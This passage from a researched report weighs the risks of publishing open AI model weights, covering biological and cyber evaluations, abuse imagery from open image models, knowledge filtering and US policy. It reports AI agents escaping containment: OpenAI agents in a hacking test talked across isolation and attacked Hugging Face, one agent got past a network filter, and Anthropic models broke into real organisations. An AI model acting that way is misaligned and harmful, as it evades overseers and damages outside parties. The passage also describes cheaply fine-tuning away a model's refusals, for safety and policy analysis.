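Both sides have a point, because a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know how much risk it would add, while a government deciding how much risk to accept needs to know the total. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends first fixing a tolerable level of risk and then measuring each addition against it, which would stop the total from rising unnoticed. But somebody has to choose that level, and in November 2026 Tse and colleagues found that nobody had yet set out thresholds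 specifically for open models.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Giving everyone a powerful model could make the world safer or more dangerous if the model helps both hackers and the people they attack. Seger and colleagues examined this question using an analysis by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. Publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It helps defenders more if it brings in many people to work on solutions, and if good solutions exist and are easy to distribute.

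Ordinary software does well on most of these counts. Attackers can often find a flaw themselves, so announcing it tells them little. A programmer can usually fix it completely, and an automatic update can deliver the fix to millions of computers.

Researchers often don't understand what causes a flaw in an AI model, their fixes tend to be partial, and people who have downloaded the model can ignore them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would favour attackers more as models became more capable. Seger and colleagues agreed but thought the effect would vary by model and use.

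This conclusion is mainly about repairing the model itself. It does not rule out using a model to repair other things, which is the use the industry's letter referred to when it said that defenders need AI comparable to the attackers'. For example, a bank that uses an open model to find a flaw in its website can fix the website, even if nobody can fix the model. Tse and colleagues agree that open models help defenders work on their own computers and depend less on a few closed providers. A closed provider may also refuse a legitimate security test because it looks like an attack.

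Defenders need the model, but they can get it without an open release. A company could give it to banks, hospitals and developers of important software a few months before anyone else and let them make repairs first. An open release gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day, and a small hospital with no security staff will probably be slower than attackers to use it. The best case for open release is that no company could identify and vet all the defenders. It might miss the small hospital, or the volunteer who maintains software that much of the internet relies on.

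Biological threats are harder to defend against than software threats because defenders can't protect people with an automatic update. In Anthropic's statement on open models, Dario Amodei warned that defences would take years and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines. A model can speed up vaccine design, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of people.

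A biological attack takes physical work as well as information. Kapoor and colleagues noted that information might not be the main obstacle, and that controls on later steps, such as who can buy the necessary materials and equipment, might protect better. Those controls would work equally well whether the attacker's advice came from an open model, a closed one or a library. Amodei fears that a future model could show people how to carry out an attack with "widely available materials". If that happened, these controls would stop very little, and limiting access to the model would matter much more.

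## What have tests and incidents shown about the added risk of open weights?

The evidence on open models varies widely by type of harm. Biology experiments have so far found that AI gives novices little extra help, although the largest experiments tested closed models. Open models can already carry out long stretches of a simulated cyberattack, which closed models could do some months earlier. By 2023, the year executives signed a statement about extinction, criminals were using open image models to make sexual abuse imagery.

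### Biological weapons

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tested open weights in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* They asked 17 people in the Boston area to pretend to be bioterrorists and find out how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The participants had one to three hours and had to be open about their pretended intentions. The researchers chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so anyone who misused the paper would probably fail to start a new pandemic.

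Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2. Meta's own chat version almost always refused. The other version, which outside developers had fine-tuned to ignore its safety training, nearly always tried to help, and all but one participant found it much more useful. Nobody obtained all the information they needed, though one person came very close. The fine-tuning that removed the refusals cost about $200. Gopal and colleagues spent another $20 training the model on virology papers, which did not appreciably change its capabilities.

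This is good evidence that people can remove a model's refusals once its weights are published. It does little to show that the altered model helped more than a search engine would have, because every participant could also search the web and no group had only the web. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection, saying that they had never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere, and that people use chatbots for things they could look up because it is easier. That is true, but a comparison group would have measured how much easier. The researchers later agreed that their study did not show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but they stood by their argument about future models.

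The weakness mattered because policy papers relied on such evidence. *Propaganda or Science*, a blog post, reviewed every citation about biological risk in a paper that, according to the post, argued for banning powerful open models. It concluded that the best evidence was a set of statements by Anthropic about data nobody outside the company could see, and that the rest depended on one experiment without a control group.

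In January 2024 two studies compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. In one, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), twelve teams of three spent up to seven weeks planning an imaginary attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9. The plans made with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to work.

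Some teams complained that their model kept refusing to answer, so they went back to using Google. That makes the result less reassuring about open weights, because somebody with the weights can remove the refusals. Mouton and colleagues added a team skilled at getting around safeguards, and it produced the highest-scoring plan. But they found that this team had succeeded mostly by reading academic papers carefully. Its score is also hard to compare with the others, because only half as many experts scored its plan and they didn't hold the round of discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

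OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) dealt with the problem of refusals more directly. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a trial of that size could detect only very large effects.

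The larger gain among biologists might mean that experts get more out of a model, or that a model without refusals is more useful to anyone. The trial can't separate the two explanations, because no student had the version without refusals. OpenAI also did not let GPT-4 browse the web or use other tools, which an attacker could add to an open model.

These findings concerned the models of 2023. A year after its first report, RAND published a much more alarming one. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* based this claim on worked examples with newer models, including the open Llama 3.1, rather than on a trial with a comparison group. Models were certainly getting better at exams. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body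 that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models first matched its experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and later beat them by up to 60 per cent.

### The laboratory trial

Someone who can answer questions about laboratory work can't necessarily do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with the practical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use as a tool. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic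 and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. But the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

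When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8 per cent of people would finish the central tasks without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Far fewer did, so if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. A large benefit for beginners is therefore unlikely with these models, but a modest one is quite possible and is the best estimate.

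The importance of a modest benefit depends on who might use it. Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years, and most of the 36 killed nobody. Making such attempts 1.4 times as likely to succeed would hardly change the harm in an average year. But people fear a single attack that starts a pandemic, and nobody can estimate the chance of that from past attacks that mostly failed.

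None of these results can show that later models are safe. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them were both improving and the participants were beginners. A trained biologist might benefit more, and OpenAI's trial found weak evidence of this. Hong and colleagues' participants also had a laboratory ready for them, so that trial did not measure whether AI would help someone set one up.

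The trial tested closed models, but its result also bears on open ones, because a closed model without its biology filters is a fair stand-in for an open model of the same ability. If open models trail closed ones by three months to a year, open models about as good as those in the trial appeared between late 2025 and the summer of 2026. The result gives some reassurance about those models and will continue to apply to them, because their weights don't improve on their own, although people may fine-tune them or connect them to better tools.

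Programs that design biological molecules are a separate worry. Most are open source and have no safeguards, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Using them has normally taken expertise, but Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects that people will soon be able to ask an AI agent in ordinary language to run them. None of the trials described here tested an AI agent running these programs.

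### Cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, researchers can let a model attack a simulated network and see how far it gets, so they don't need to recruit people and wait weeks. These tests have produced much better measurements of how open models compare with closed ones.

In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports tests of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks such as finding a flaw in a program. The tasks ranged in difficulty from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

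AISI also tested them on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released almost seven months earlier. AISI put the overall gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released in most of 2025. The gap was slightly larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in hacking.

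Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the best closed models by about three months on average on an index combining many benchmarks. At that time, AISI was measuring a lag of six to ten months for cyberattacks. One possible reason for the difference is that developers can train a model towards well-known public benchmarks but not towards AISI's private tasks.

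The next open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was stronger. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in the days before Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and the best American models on "The Last Ones" and on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American models' average on ExploitBench.

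| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Average steps completed on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, running any code the attacker likes on the target. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps on the simulated network in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack a small, badly defended company network on its own if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack. The simulation had no staff watching for intruders, as a real company might.

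These scores are for American models with their safeguards switched off, so they don't show what the public can get from them. An ordinary customer who asks a closed model to break into a network may get less help than Kimi K3 would give, even though the closed model is far more capable. Open models can also cost less to run. AISI estimates that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

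### What a lag of a few months is worth

AISI described the gap between open and closed models as time to prepare. If a closed laboratory gives defenders early access in April to a model that finds serious software flaws, and the gap is four to seven months, they have until sometime between August and November to fix those flaws before an open model can find them too. Until then, attackers who want this ability must get it from a company that can refuse them.

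In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. Three months later, the open model Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading models. AISI warned that its figure of four to seven months for the lag between open and closed models could not be used to predict how soon an open model would match a jump that large.

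The time helps only defenders who have access to the closed model and the staff to act on what it finds, and a few months is very little if the defence is a vaccine.

Even if closed models reach every dangerous ability first, open models can still add risk if they give attackers help that closed models don't.

### Sexual abuse imagery

AI-generated child sexual abuse material was already a documented harm in 2023. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and has it taken down, reported that October that users of a single dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Most of those were so realistic that the law treats them like photographs. The Foundation found that offenders could legally download everything they needed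 and make as many images as they wanted offline, where nobody could detect them.

Thiel and colleagues had also linked most such images to Stable Diffusion. The problem was still fairly small in 2023 but has grown since. The Foundation counted 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, though those totals don't show how many came from open models.

This is the strongest case that open weights have already added to a serious harm, though one unrelated to extinction. Offenders were adapting the models to depict particular children, and a company running a closed image service could have blocked their requests and reported them.

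Openness also helped expose part of the cause. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a collection of links to images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. He found more than 3,000 suspected child sexual abuse images, and child-protection organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. He could search the collection because it was public, whereas outsiders can't search the training data of most closed models.

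Closed services can also fail to prevent misuse. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. xAI restricted the feature in January after regulators in several countries objected. By then a great many people had been harmed, but xAI could change the service for everyone at once, which Stability AI could not do for the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's laptops.

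### Attacking a model before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to find out what the most dangerous altered copy could do. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before it released gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, as a capable attacker might. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles by writing and running code.

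Even after this training, the model did worse in both fields than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. It was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish the model.

This is a much better test than checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because it assumes that somebody will remove the refusals. Participants in the laboratory trial had o3 among their models, with no biology filters, and still got little measurable benefit. That result indirectly supports OpenAI's judgement that gpt-oss would not help beginners much.

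The method depends on the testers being at least as good as future attackers, who will have more time and better tools. OpenAI was also judging its own product. The test does not protect anyone by itself, because if the altered model had been dangerous, OpenAI would still have had to keep the weights private or find a way to make a safer version.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere, tests one way to make open-weight models safer. Developers usually train a model without filtering out dangerous material and then teach it to refuse some questions, so anyone who removes the refusals can still get at the dangerous knowledge. The researchers instead filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models knew much less about the filtered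 subject than models trained on unfiltered data, and performed as well on unrelated subjects.

Researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of this text, far more than it takes to defeat safeguards that developers add after training. This is the most encouraging result so far for people who want to publish weights safely. To undo the filtering, an attacker needs computing power and a large collection of the right documents, and most people who could assemble that collection would not need the model's help.

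Filtering did not stop the models from using the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so someone could recover part of it by connecting a filtered model to a search engine. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Filtering is also hard to apply to hacking, because a model that is good at writing and debugging code already has most of the skills it needs to attack software.

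Modular training is meant to keep dangerous knowledge available to the doctors and researchers who need it. The developer steers what the model learns from dangerous material into a separate set of weights, which it can delete before publishing the rest. It could offer the complete model through its own service to people it has vetted.

In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic reported testing this idea on a small model trained on Wikipedia. They confined most of its knowledge of biology to certain weights, then removed those weights. Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning took about seven times as many steps as it did after an older technique that removes knowledge once training is finished. The method also worked better than filtering the training data when some of the dangerous text was mislabeled. But restoring the knowledge may still be practical, since the older technique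 took little effort to undo, and the experiment doesn't show whether the separation would hold in a model thousands of times larger. A model with its biology knowledge removed could also still use information about the subject supplied in a prompt.

### When closed laboratories lost control

The most serious incidents of 2026 involved closed models. In July, some OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. It also found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test was being scored.

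At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. The earliest of these tests took place in April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers, according to Anadolu Agency.

Keeping the weights private did not prevent these incidents. Nobody had leaked or stolen the models, and the companies' own staff were running them. These cases challenge the view that closed development is safe because professionals are in charge. They are also closer to what people who fear extinction had warned about than any known misuse of an open model, since the agents did things nobody had asked them to do.

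But the companies could stop the agents once they learned what the agents were doing. OpenAI contained the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and it later paused some of its training. In September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI halted the run. OpenAI could not have stopped downloaded copies of a model in the same way.

That control is less useful if the company is slow to notice a problem. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's tests had been going wrong for about three months before it told the public. A faster or more destructive attack could have done its damage during either delay.

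Open-weight models also helped Hugging Face fend off the attack, according to The Decoder. This is one case, but it supports the argument that defenders need models they can run themselves.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, came out before these incidents. It said open-weight models greatly benefit research and business, especially people with few resources, and listed much the same drawbacks that Seger and colleagues had identified in 2023. It also noted that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Many of those safeguards are filters that run on the company's own computers, so a developer cannot release them with a model's weights.

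## What did the United States do about open models after the 2023 warnings?

Between the warnings of 2023 and November 2026, neither the federal government nor California stopped an American developer from publishing a model's weights. Federal officials studied open weights on President Biden's orders and advised against restricting them. California's legislature passed a bill that might have discouraged companies from releasing very large open models, but the governor vetoed it. President Trump's administration has promoted American open models and worried about Chinese ones. In 2026 it briefly forced two leading models off the market, both of them closed models.

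### Biden's executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. A president uses an executive order to direct federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it. The Federal Register published the full text as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

The order was aimed at "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that are very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Biden's officials gave three examples: such a model might make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".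 The last example is close to what people who feared extinction had warned about.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. This suited open models, because users can remove the safeguards.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to require companies developing these models to report to the government. They had to disclose their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than Meta had used for Llama 2. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations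 a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ in under 12 days.

These rules only required companies to report information. A company could submit its test results and publish the model's weights the next day, whatever the results showed.

Biden's order dealt with open models directly in one short section. It said that publishing a model's weights could greatly benefit innovation but could also endanger security, for example by letting users remove the model's safeguards. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy.

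The order's opening paragraph mentions fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and national security. The word "extinction" does not appear in the order. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told reporters that Biden had been alarmed by fake images of himself and his dog, and by hearing what voice cloning could do (Fortune, 2023). Another Fortune (2023) article said that the latest *Mission: Impossible*, in which the villain is a rogue AI, had helped inspire the order after Biden watched it at Camp David. Reed said only that the film would have given Biden plenty more to worry about if he had not already been worried. Biden had by then spent months in meetings on the subject, so the film is a weak explanation for the order.

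Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London that broadened the meaning of "existential". She asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. Her question suggests that the administration was not preoccupied with extinction.

The best evidence linking the order to the extinction warnings is who helped write it. Politico reported in December 2023 that staff at RAND, the research organisation that later ran the trial of planned biological attacks, had given the White House "substantial" drafts, especially for the part with the reporting duty and the study of open weights. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in a letter the committee published (2024) that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress the month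 before. He also noted that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk and related subjects, and that RAND's chief executive was a trustee of a body overseeing Anthropic. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, written by a critic, put the funding at $25 million.

RAND's spokesperson said RAND's role was to make initial recommendations for some provisions. In a statement for the Washington Examiner article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, said he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

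Cruz's letter is openly partisan. Its main complaint is that the order was a plan to censor Americans, a claim that the section on weapons, computing clusters and safety tests does little to support. But its account of RAND's role is plausible, and it suggests that people funded because of their concern about catastrophe helped shape the most important part of the order. On open weights, though, they obtained only a study. RAND's own trial, published less than three months later, found that language models had not significantly improved the plans of would-be attackers, so its researchers were not simply producing evidence for restrictions.

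### The advice to monitor

The NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, conducted the study. It received 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024. Its officials considered restricting the publication of weights, and also simply accepting and promoting openness, but chose to watch for dangers and prepare to act.

Officials started from marginal risk, the harm that open weights add to what is already possible without them. When considering any proposal to restrict publication, they also had to ask whether a new model would add substantially to the risk from weights that were already public. This condition is open to the "boiling frog" objection that each new model could add only a little risk while the total grew large. The NTIA partly anticipated this problem when it warned that the existence of unsafe models did not make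 it wise to publish another equally unsafe one.

NTIA officials found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions on open models were justified, or to rule them out for the future. They wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. They found the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, partly because hackers already had free tools and might not want to take the time to learn new ones. They also feared that restrictions would drive investment and talented people to more permissive countries, and leave the United States and its allies with less say over how models spread.

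The NTIA also acknowledged a weakness in waiting for evidence, since proof that a model is too dangerous to publish might appear only after someone has published it. Its *Recommendations* proposed treating closed models as an early warning. The government would measure what the NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining some ability and an open model matching it. For each danger, officials would choose warning signs, set a threshold and prepare a response. If the signs crossed the threshold, the government might require a licence before release or allow the public to use a model only through a hosted service. The NTIA thought such measures would burden open developers heavily and should require significant evidence.

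This plan is sensible if officials have enough time to carry it out. In July 2026, AISI estimated that they would have four to seven months for hacking. In that time, they would have to notice the new ability, agree on what it meant and find the legal power to act, perhaps by asking Congress for it. The NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks.

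The NTIA's study barely discussed extinction. Its section on public safety covered weapons and cyberattacks but not models that evade human control, although Biden's definition of dual-use foundation models had included them. "Control risks" appeared only in a list of open questions. A restriction based on Biden's definition would also not have covered the models behind the best-documented harm, sexual abuse imagery. The NTIA noted that people make it with image models far too small to meet the definition.

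The Commerce Department presented the advice as an endorsement of openness. Its fact sheet, NTIA (2024), recommended that the government "refrain from restricting the availability of open model weights for currently available systems". The PBS headline *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (2024) was a fair summary, including the qualifier "for now".

The Biden administration took the same approach in January 2025, a week before it left office. The Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since foreign governments could already download something better. Officials said the benefits of publishing weights were greater than the risks for now. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the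 rule.

### California's attempt

The bill most closely connected with the extinction warnings was a state bill, California's SB 1047, which Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. California allows outside groups to formally sponsor bills, and one of the sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction nine months earlier. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill.

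The text was about "critical harms" rather than extinction. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or caused at least $500 million in damage, and comparable harm from crimes a model committed with little human oversight. The last category could cover an AI system pursuing its own aims, but most of the list was about people misusing models.

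In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. AiNews' *Commerce Department Backs ‘Open’ AI Models, Calls for Risk Monitoring* mentioned the computing threshold as the bill neared passage. No open model at the time was large enough to be covered. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the weights from theft and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or help cause critical harm, and it could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

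Open-source developers were most worried about the shutdown duty. Critics read an early version as requiring developers to be able to shut down copies held by others, which would have made it impossible to publish weights lawfully. Wiener amended the bill so that the duty covered only copies the developer controlled, which would have allowed developers to release weights openly and still comply.

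The rules for altered copies ("derivatives" in the bill) were harder to satisfy. The original developer also had to take care that derivatives would not cause critical harm. Responsibility passed to someone else only if that person fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so the original developer would have remained responsible for nearly all the altered copies that people worried about.

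On 8 August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent Wiener their objections in a letter published by Mozilla (2024). They supported responsible development and praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, but thought the bill as it stood would harm researchers and small businesses. The bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, and explained this mainly by saying that it did not mean certainty. The three organisations thought that developers acting in good faith might be unable to identify tests that would provide such assurance, especially for derivatives. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

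They also objected to a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, which from 2027 could decide which models the law covered. They feared that start-ups and universities would soon exceed the existing threshold, and wanted the bill to require the agency to update its criteria regularly as models proved harmless. They found the bill's definition of open source too narrow, because many developers publish weights with some restrictions on their use.

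The comparison with a word processor was the weakest part of the letter. A ransom note does far less harm than a mass-casualty attack, and the bill did not hold developers responsible for information that people could readily find elsewhere. The objection about derivatives was much stronger. A developer can test a few dangerous modifications itself, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, but it cannot foresee everything others will do with a model over several years.

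A week after the letter, Wiener accepted several changes, many of them proposed by Anthropic. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American law, instead of giving reasonable assurance. The changes removed the Frontier Model Division and the threat of prosecution for perjury. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties before a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, also added in this round, protected small developers who adapted someone else's model. These changes addressed much of the complaint about vagueness and the agency, but the original developer remained responsible for cheap alterations. When the legislature passed the bill at the end of August, Mozilla still warned of serious harm to open source.

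Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the legislature, he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using a system in a high-risk setting, and imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large system. Jeremy Howard and Andrew Ng had made a similar argument for regulating uses instead of models. But Newsom did not give harm to open-source developers as a reason. He agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

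Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when they release it. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who reveal dangers. It does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, make them answerable for derivatives, or forbid the release of a model judged too risky.

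SB 53 does not restrict open models, and an open developer can comply with all of this. The law counts giving other people a model to copy or modify as a release, so publishing weights triggers a report, just as launching a service does. Its security provisions cover only unreleased weights. The law is also more explicit than its predecessor about loss of control, one of the main fears of 2023, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

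### DeepSeek and the change of government

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. AGORA, a database of AI rules, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) printed at the end of the month. The new order directed officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's order, undo any that stood in the way of American leadership in AI, and write an action plan.

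On the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best on several tests of reasoning. Its licence let anyone use, alter and sell it. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day, and Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. R1 changed the argument about open models, but DeepSeek had nothing to do with the revocation, which the Republican Party had promised in its election platform six months earlier.

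Before R1, people who wanted to keep powerful models closed could hope to make much progress by regulating a few American companies, because Meta had published the most prominent open models. After R1, an American restriction would still have left the public with an excellent open model from China. The NTIA had already warned that restrictions might help foreign competitors, and R1 gave officials a well-known example of one. It also gave them a new reason to worry about open weights, because a cheap and capable Chinese model could spread among American companies.

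The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, said that the federal government should create a supportive environment for open-source and open-weight models but leave decisions about release to developers. The plan gave mostly practical reasons: start-ups could build on open models without depending on one supplier, businesses and government agencies could keep sensitive data on their own machines, and academics needed weights for rigorous experiments. It also said that open models had "geostrategic value" because they might become the standard around the world, and that this standard should reflect American values.

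The plan proposed modest measures to make it easier for start-ups and researchers to get computing power and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. Another section directed officials to test leading models for risks involving cyberattacks and weapons, and to examine Chinese models for signs of Communist Party influence. The plan did not give extinction as a reason for any of these measures.

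The plan most closely matched one of the NTIA's three policies, promoting openness. This made little immediate difference to a company such as Meta, because Biden's officials hadn't restricted it either. But the NTIA had wanted the government to decide in advance what evidence would justify a restriction, and the plan included no similar proposal for open weights.

### Closed models under control, open models exempt

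In June 2026 the Trump administration briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to temporarily disable two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Shepard and Eastland reported this in an article about the dispute over open weights and wrote that Silicon Valley companies had complained about such improvised decisions.

Anthropic's public warnings about what its Mythos models could do probably helped make officials nervous, but the company might have faced the same controls without them. According to NAM's *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*, the White House mentioned software flaws found by models like Mythos when Trump signed an order on the oversight of powerful systems. Those flaws were real, and government testers had measured the models' hacking ability for themselves. If the warnings did contribute to the controls, their effect was the opposite of what critics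 had predicted in 2023, since a closed company lost its products for a while and open developers lost nothing.

Under Trump's new order, companies could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models a month before release. An earlier version, which he had postponed signing, would have asked for up to 90 days. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models were exempt from the resulting guidelines and that the White House had no plans to publish the guidelines.

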